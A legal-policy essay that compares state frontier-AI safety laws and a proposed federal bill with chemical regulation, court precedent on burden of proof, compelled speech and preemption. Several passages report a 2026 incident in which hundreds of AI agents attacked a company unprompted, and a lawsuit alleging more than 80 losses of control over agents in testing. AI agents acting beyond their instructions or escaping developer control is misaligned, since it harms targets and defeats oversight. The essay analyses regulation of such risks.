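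Other companies have changed their products. The best-known example is Gillette, which removed the solvent trichloroethylene from its Liquid Paper correction fluid after a lawsuit. Such changes can help buyers far from California, because a company that sells nationally may not want to make two versions. They are hard to count, however, because a product that no longer contains a listed chemical carries no warning label. The law's critics can point to needless warnings in cafés and car parks, which are easier to see. The law's benefits are therefore probably larger than they look, though it is difficult to say by how much.

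### Listed substances and imagined disasters

Congress could name benzene and asbestos because researchers had already linked them to disease. The FDA can ban a dye only after somebody has found that it causes cancer, and California can't require a warning until it has listed the chemical. The legislatures that wrote the AI laws had no such evidence. No frontier model is known to have contributed to an incident that killed or seriously injured more than 50 people. So the legislatures named the outcome and used computing power to decide which models to cover.

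The AI laws have one advantage over the list of air pollutants, because they cover a new model as soon as its training passes the threshold, without anyone having to list it. The drawback is that developers have no accepted test, comparable to a cancer study in rats, for whether a model can cause the outcome in the definition.

The Delaney cases suggest that courts would apply the harm threshold literally, even to an incident that fell one casualty short. Courts would have more freedom in deciding whether a risk is "material". Developers can argue that a remote chance of disaster is too small to count, which would be similar to the *de minimis* exception that the FDA and EPA failed to obtain.

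A legislature could copy Proposition 65 more closely by requiring a developer to publish a warning unless it proved that its model posed no significant risk of catastrophe. None of the three states has done this. If the threshold for significant risk were one in 100,000, probably no developer could prove this with today's methods, so every frontier model would carry the same warning and readers couldn't use it to tell which models were dangerous.

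The closest precedent for the AI laws is the part of the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments that deals with accidental releases of dangerous chemicals. A leak at a plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands in 1984, and another in West Virginia had injured hundreds the following year. Congress told EPA to list the most dangerous substances and set a threshold quantity for each. A company that holds more than that quantity must file a risk management plan. The plan covers a worst-case release, measures to prevent accidents and the response if one happens. It resembles a frontier AI framework, but the company must send it to federal, state and local officials.

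Congress went further than the AI laws in two ways. It gave companies that handle extremely hazardous substances a general duty to "design and maintain a safe facility", whether or not EPA has listed the substance. New York's original AI bill had a comparable duty to implement safeguards, but the legislature later deleted it. Congress also created an independent board to investigate accidents, and a single death is enough to start an investigation.

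EPA still has to consider evidence of risk when it chooses substances for this programme's list. It must weigh how likely a release is, how severe the effects would be and how many people might be exposed. It can draw on past accidents and on what is known about each chemical. A company can estimate its worst case from the quantity in its largest tank and how the gas would spread downwind. An AI developer knows how much computing power it used to train a model, but nobody has a formula for estimating casualties from that number.

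## Whether the definition avoids the agency's burden

State legislatures never had to meet OSHA's burden of finding a significant risk before regulating. In the Benzene case, the Supreme Court interpreted one federal statute that binds one federal agency, so the legislatures of California, New York and Illinois were free to create duties without such a finding. It is less clear whether a similar burden will apply when someone tries to enforce, extend or challenge the AI laws. The Benzene decision doesn't answer that question, and it applies to AI only by analogy.

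### What a court asks of a legislature

When a company challenges an ordinary business regulation as arbitrary, the court applies rational-basis review and upholds the law if any conceivable set of facts could justify it. The usual authority is *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993). Congress had required a local franchise for satellite television systems that linked separately owned buildings, but not for those serving buildings under common ownership. Operators argued that the distinction made no sense. The Supreme Court upheld it based on reasons Congress might have had, and said that a legislature may act on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data".

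The harm threshold is very hard to challenge under this test. The Court added that when a legislature has to draw a line somewhere, its exact position is "virtually unreviewable", so a developer would fail if it argued that California had no reason to choose 50 people over 100. Justice Stevens, who had written the main opinion in the Benzene case, agreed with the result in *Beach* but thought the test so loose that hardly any law could fail it.

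The legislatures needed this freedom because their findings fall well short of a finding of significant risk. California's and New York's findings record only "concern" about capabilities that advanced systems "could have". Another finding in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) is that incident reports will help the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge". OSHA would have lost if it had offered such statements in support of an exposure limit.

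Governor Newsom asked for more evidence than the courts require, though his demand was political and no court could have enforced it. In his 2024 veto of SB 1047, he argued that AI regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science", according to *California's AI Contradiction*, a commentary from R Street, a free-market think tank. He agreed with the bill's author that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, but objected that the bill was not informed by an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading.

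The expert group he convened responded with *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which draws on empirical research, historical analysis, modelling and simulations. In a May 2026 order, the Governor of California (2026) described the group's work as "empirical, science-based analysis" of what frontier models can do and the risks that follow. The legislature therefore had this evidence when it passed SB 53, and it still wrote "concern". Perhaps the evidence didn't support a stronger word, or perhaps nobody saw a reason to argue for one, since rational-basis review doesn't depend on it.

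### The choice Rehnquist wanted

Justice Rehnquist faulted Congress for leaving the hard choice in OSHA's statute to someone else. Defenders of the statutory definition can say that it avoids this fault, because elected legislators voted for the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. Any voter can read those numbers, no official can change them, and voters know whom to blame if the numbers turn out to be badly chosen.

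But in the Benzene case, industry, unions and government all accepted that leukaemia was a terrible disease. They disagreed about how likely it was at 10 parts per million of benzene and how much companies should spend to make it less likely. The state legislatures put a figure on severity, which was not in dispute in 1980, and addressed the disputed questions with the word "material".

The legislatures also let each large developer decide what probability of disaster to tolerate, whereas Congress left its choice to the Secretary of Labor, who must hold hearings and defend the result in court. Courts are sometimes wary of laws that let private companies make rules for other people, but a developer's thresholds bind only the developer, so that objection would probably fail. Five companies could therefore tolerate five different probabilities of disaster, none of them chosen by a public body.

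### Duties that never needed a finding

A simpler explanation is that the legislatures had no such burden to avoid. Governments have seldom had to prove a significant risk when they only require information, and the AI laws seem fairly ordinary compared with OSHA's monitoring rules or the reporting duty in section 8(e) of TSCA.

This is mostly right, except that section 4 of TSCA requires EPA to show a more-than-theoretical basis for suspecting a chemical before it orders tests. If the states had copied section 4, an official would have needed some basis for suspecting each model. For hacking and loss of control, the test results that California's legislators had in 2025 might have been enough, and the Hugging Face intrusion would surely have been enough in 2026. Suspicion about biological weapons would have been harder to support because the evidence was weaker.

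So a state could probably have met a light burden of this kind for some risks. The bigger problem would have been delay, as it has been for OSHA and EPA. Developers often replace a model within a year. An official who needed a year to justify testing one model, with a lawsuit to follow, might get permission only after the developer had withdrawn the model. By using computing power as the trigger, the legislatures avoided a separate argument about every new release, and that probably matters more to them than being excused from proof.

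### Whether the burden moved

The AI laws have moved the work of assessment to developers, and prosecutors must prove violations, so critics could say that the legislatures handed the burden to both. But developers don't carry a burden of proof like the one Proposition 65 puts on businesses, because a developer that can't show its model is safe may still release it.

The claim holds better for prosecutors, and a case now illustrates this. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that his office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" and described the company's conduct as a public nuisance. The complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but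 had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). It also pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published since July.

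Bonta is relying on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on the law of public nuisance. Neither Xinhua nor the Associated Press mentions SB 53, though the Unfair Competition Law forbids "unlawful" practices and so lets prosecutors use it to enforce other statutes. To win on nuisance, he will generally have to prove a substantial and unreasonable interference with rights that the public shares. California courts decide what is unreasonable by weighing the gravity of the harm against the usefulness of the conduct, much as EPA once weighed chemicals. He will therefore need evidence of how dangerous the testing was, which he would not need for most violations of SB 53.

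The penalties would be small by OpenAI's standards. The state is asking for $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, so if a court counted each of the 80 incidents once, the total would be $400,000. The orders matter more, because Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI stop the practices he complains of, and an order like that can substantively limit how a company develops its models.

### Postponed until somebody wants a limit

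Bonta's suit also fits the theory that the legislatures only postponed the burden. Ziosi, Singer and their co-authors at Carnegie argue that SB 53 is meant to gather evidence for later policies. If so, the states have only reached the testing stage, and whoever wants to restrict a model will need proof that it is dangerous, as EPA does for a chemical under TSCA.

The need for proof depends on who imposes the restriction. If a state passed a law forbidding anyone to train a model with more than 10^27 operations, a court would look only for a rational basis, unless the developer could point to a constitutional right that the law infringed. If the state instead let an agency cap training "where necessary to prevent catastrophic risk", the agency would have to justify every cap it set. New York's deleted deployment ban set a vague standard in the statute itself, so the argument about risk would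 have gone before a trial judge.

Postponement is therefore a good description only if legislators give the next set of powers to officials, as most current proposals would.

### Rules in New York

New York's AI office has more power to write rules than California's Office of Emergency Services has under SB 53. Section 1429 of the act, as published by the New York State Senate, authorises the office to adopt rules "as needed" to implement the law. The office may also "consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if it determines that they will facilitate safety and transparency. A company might argue that the power to "consider" requirements does not include the power to impose them, but the office's general power to adopt rules probably defeats that argument.

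A company could challenge a rule under Article 78, New York's ordinary procedure for contesting decisions by state officials. The court would ask whether the rule is arbitrary and capricious or has a rational basis. This test is more demanding than the similarly worded one for statutes, because judges look at the reasons the agency actually had. In 1991 the state's highest court struck down a cut in Medicaid payments to nursing homes because officials had no sound factual basis for its size.

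What the office has to prove depends on what the statute asks it to determine. For example, to require a full technical report after every critical safety incident, it would only have to explain why the information would be useful.

New York's courts also ask whether an agency has made a choice that belongs to the legislature. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the same high court struck down a state health council's ban on smoking in many indoor public places. The judges didn't doubt that smoke was harmful, but they objected that the council had granted exemptions for economic reasons, written its rules without guidance from the legislature, acted on an issue that legislators had tried for years to agree on, and needed no special expertise to do so. In 2014 the court used similar reasoning to strike down New York City's 16-ounce limit on sugary drinks.

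A rule against deploying dangerous models would probably fail under *Boreali* however good the evidence, because the legislature enacted such a ban and then repealed it. A rule that put a number on "material" would be a closer case. If the office declared that any yearly chance above one in 10,000 is material, it could argue that it was filling in a detail. The office belongs to the Department of Financial Services, which supervises insurers and has some experience with the odds of rare disasters. A developer would reply that how much risk to tolerate is a choice for elected legislators. The office would also need a reason for choosing one in 10,000 over one in 1,000, and it could hardly give one without evidence about how likely these disasters are.

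New York's office can't change the harm threshold by rule, but it can recommend a change in its annual report, which must include any updates the office proposes to the act. California's annual review doesn't cover the threshold, although the Governor of California (2025) announced on signing SB 53 that the Department of Technology would recommend "appropriate updates to the law". According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier draft would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by rule. That power would not have covered the size of the harm.

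### Compelled speech

A developer's best way to force a state to produce evidence would be to argue that the reporting duties violate the First Amendment. Freedom of speech includes a right not to speak, and when a law infringes that right, judges stop supplying reasons on the legislature's behalf. In *Turner Broadcasting System v. FCC* (1994), a case about a law requiring cable companies to carry local stations, the leading opinion asked whether Congress had drawn reasonable inferences "based on substantial evidence". OSHA has to meet a standard with the same name. The case went back for 18 more months of fact-finding before the Supreme Court upheld the law.

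How much evidence a state needs depends on what it makes a company say. The easiest test for the state to meet applies to "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a company's own products or services, but a state can still fail it. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) the Supreme Court considered a California law that made pregnancy centres without a medical licence announce that fact. The Court said a disclosure must address a harm that is "potentially real not purely hypothetical", and California had no evidence that women were unaware that the centres were unlicensed.

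"Concern" about what systems "could" do looks weak when measured against that phrase. The states could bring better evidence to court, including the intrusions of 2026, than they put in their findings. Those intrusions support the fears about hacking and loss of control much more strongly than the fear of AI-assisted weapons.

Developers could also argue for a stricter test, and two 2024 Ninth Circuit decisions would help them. *X Corp. v. Bonta* concerned a California law that required large social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech, disinformation and other contested categories. The court held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it forced companies to take positions on political controversies. A few weeks earlier, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the court had blocked a requirement that online businesses assess and report the risk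 that their services would expose children to harmful content.

A frontier AI framework resembles those reports, since a company uses it to tell the state and the public how it thinks about a danger. The states would answer that whether a model can troubleshoot the synthesis of a nerve agent is a technical question, whereas what counts as hate speech is a matter of opinion. That distinction seems sound for test results, but it is weaker where a company has to explain which risks it considers serious, because experts disagree about those.

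In *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), the Ninth Circuit held that California could not force companies to print a cancer warning about the weedkiller glyphosate that so many scientists disputed. The state had listed glyphosate under Proposition 65 after an international agency classified it as a probable carcinogen, but EPA and other regulators disagreed. The AI laws avoid this problem because they prescribe the topics of a report and leave the conclusions to the company, which may truthfully report that its model poses no catastrophic risk. A law that made every developer label its models as potentially catastrophic would be much easier to challenge, and the state would need something close to proof of the risk to defend it.

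Even a successful challenge might not invalidate a whole act. New York's includes a severability clause, so if a court struck down the duty to publish, the duty to file confidential incident reports could remain in force.

### Commerce between the states

Federal judges can strike down a state law whose burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. Safety evidence has decided such cases. Iowa barred 65-foot double-trailer trucks from its highways as dangerous. The Supreme Court struck down the ban in 1981, after trial evidence suggested that the trucks were as safe as those Iowa allowed.

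The AI laws are less vulnerable to this challenge than Iowa's law was. In 2023 the Court refused to strike down California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cramped pens, even though farmers in other states would bear most of the cost, and several justices doubted that judges should weigh such costs and benefits. New York's act applies only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. The three states also copied one another's definitions, so a company can largely comply with all three laws by preparing one framework and meeting the shortest reporting deadline. If a fourth state adopted a different harm threshold with its own tests, the extra cost would be easier to prove, and the state might then need evidence of what its version achieved.

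### Federal preemption

The Trump administration has tried to remove state AI laws in a way that doesn't depend on evidence of risk. An executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge the laws, and in March 2026 the White House urged Congress to preempt those that impose undue burdens. The law firm client alert *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (Ropes & Gray, 2026) describes both steps. Preemption means that a valid federal law displaces a conflicting state one. The president can't preempt state laws by order alone, so the task force has to find a federal statute or constitutional rule that the state law violates. If it finds one, the state law loses even if the legislature had strong evidence for it.

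Congress could pass the missing statute. Representative Lori Trahan has published a draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on her website. The draft, dated 22 July, names Representative Jay Obernolte as its sponsor and would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency, outside audits or incident reports about catastrophic risk. The three state laws mostly cover these subjects. It is unclear whether the ban would reach laws already in force, because "new" could exempt them, but the ban covers enforcing laws as well as adopting them. Generally applicable laws would survive, presumably including the nuisance law behind Bonta's suit.

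The bill uses the states' definition of catastrophic risk, with the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. It adds cyber weapons to the weapons pathway, and it makes theft of a model's weights or loss of control reportable even if nobody is hurt. The Hugging Face intrusion would very likely have qualified as a loss of control.

### What the Commerce Department would have to find

The FRONTIER Act's larger change is to give the definition to a federal agency. The Commerce Department would have several powers that require quite different findings.

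| Power in the July draft | What the department must determine first |
|---|---|
| Set minimum requirements for frameworks | Nothing about risk, though the rules must cover the listed topics |
| Raise the computing, revenue or spending thresholds | Which models and developers present catastrophic risk |
| License an independent verifier | That its methods are adequate to ensure acceptable mitigation |
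| Suspend a model for up to 45 days | A preliminary determination of "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| Suspend a model for 90 days, renewable | A written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk", with its factual basis |

An emergency order against a model is the closest equivalent to an OSHA limit, but the Commerce Department would have to act far faster than OSHA does. After a provisional order, the developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary of Commerce has 30 days from that request to hold it and decide. The Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. If the department has not issued a final order by the 45th day, the suspension lapses. A final order lasts 90 days, whereas an OSHA limit stays in force until the agency changes it. The Secretary would therefore need a new finding about every three months to keep a model off the market for a year.

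A court could set aside a final order only if it was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. Courts often treat this standard as much the same as the substantial-evidence test OSHA faced on questions of fact, although it sounds more lenient. The Benzene decision would be a leading precedent here on federal agencies that replace a finding with a presumption. A Secretary who presumed that every model above some size was an imminent danger would be repeating OSHA's mistake.

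The bill leaves unclear how much the Secretary would have to show, because it defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A model that creates a material chance of disaster ten years from now arguably poses a risk that is present today. On that reading, "imminent" adds almost nothing. A judge would probably require more, since the bill treats these orders as emergency measures, but how likely the disaster must be again depends on the word "material". After the Hugging Face intrusion, for example, the Secretary could have shown that hundreds of agents attacked a company without being told to, but would still have had to explain why the next attack might cause a billion dollars of damage.

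The bill does address probability elsewhere. Independent verifiers would judge whether the largest developers had reduced risk to an acceptable level. Risk is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, with both adjusted for probability. A model worth $10 billion a year could therefore pass with up to a 1 in 100 chance each year of a $1 trillion disaster. The rule is as clear as any in the field, but it allows more valuable models to carry more risk, and it puts the burden of estimating both the benefits and the risk on a private firm.

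That burden could stall this part of the bill. Before licensing a verifier, the department has to find that every element of the verifier's plan is adequate to ensure acceptable mitigation, and critics of another federal proposal have pointed out that there is no agreed way to test for several of these risks. Companies have to hire a verifier only after the department has licensed one, so if officials took the required finding literally, they might license nobody and the duty would never take effect. They would more likely accept imperfect methods and hope that no court examined the finding closely.

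The July text may already be out of date. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a post on a risk-management site, describes an updated FRONTIER Act that would set a federal floor for state laws, which suggests that the sponsors have softened the preemption clause. The same post covers the SAFE AI Act, a rival bill that three representatives released in outline on 19 November. That bill would let officials stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Someone would have to determine that a model poses such a danger, but the outline, as the post describes it, sets no standard of evidence.

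### California's next law

California is considering similar powers. In September Newsom revived the "kill switch" from the bill he had vetoed (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). The recommendations that followed on 18 November go further. Under them, the state would set baseline safety standards itself, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly in January (Newsroom America, *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January*, 2026).

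Newsom has also told agencies to speed up work under two recently signed laws. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. As the governor's office describes them, both laws regulate the people who examine models. An official who decides whether an auditor is independent doesn't need to find that any model is dangerous. But the auditors' reports could later provide evidence for such a finding, so it matters who pays them. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that a METR staff member described "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs at a state senate hearing, and that the recommendations suggest the state could assign auditors to companies.

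Baseline standards would be subject to a rule that hardly applies under SB 53. When a California agency writes a regulation, it normally has to demonstrate the regulation's "necessity" for achieving the purpose of the statute behind it. The agency must do this with substantial evidence, which can include studies and expert opinion. The state's Office of Administrative Law checks this before the regulation takes effect, and a court can check it again.

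Suppose an agency wanted every large developer to be able to shut down a model within an hour. If the statute's purpose were to ensure that companies can stop their models, the agency would need evidence that an hour was technically sensible. If the purpose were to reduce catastrophic risk, it would need evidence that slower shutdowns made a catastrophe more likely. The agency would not have to show a one in 1,000 risk, or any other fixed number, in either case. Legislators who wanted to spare the agency a long dispute could state the purpose narrowly, write the one-hour limit into the statute, or exempt the first set of standards from the usual procedure.

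The shutdown power is harder to assess. CalMatters reports that it would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone awry, so the agency could point to a specific event. If the statute allowed officials to act on the loss of control alone, they could avoid estimating the odds of a future disaster. If it required a catastrophic risk, they would have to argue during an emergency about whether more than 50 people could be harmed.

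The most drastic proposal concerns recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, whom Newsroom America quotes praising the recommendations, says they include a ban on it, but the governor's office describes a power to cap it. A prosecutor enforcing a ban would have to prove only that a company had engaged in recursive self-improvement, whereas an agency setting a cap would have to decide how much was too much and defend that figure with evidence. Developers would have strong reason to challenge the figure.
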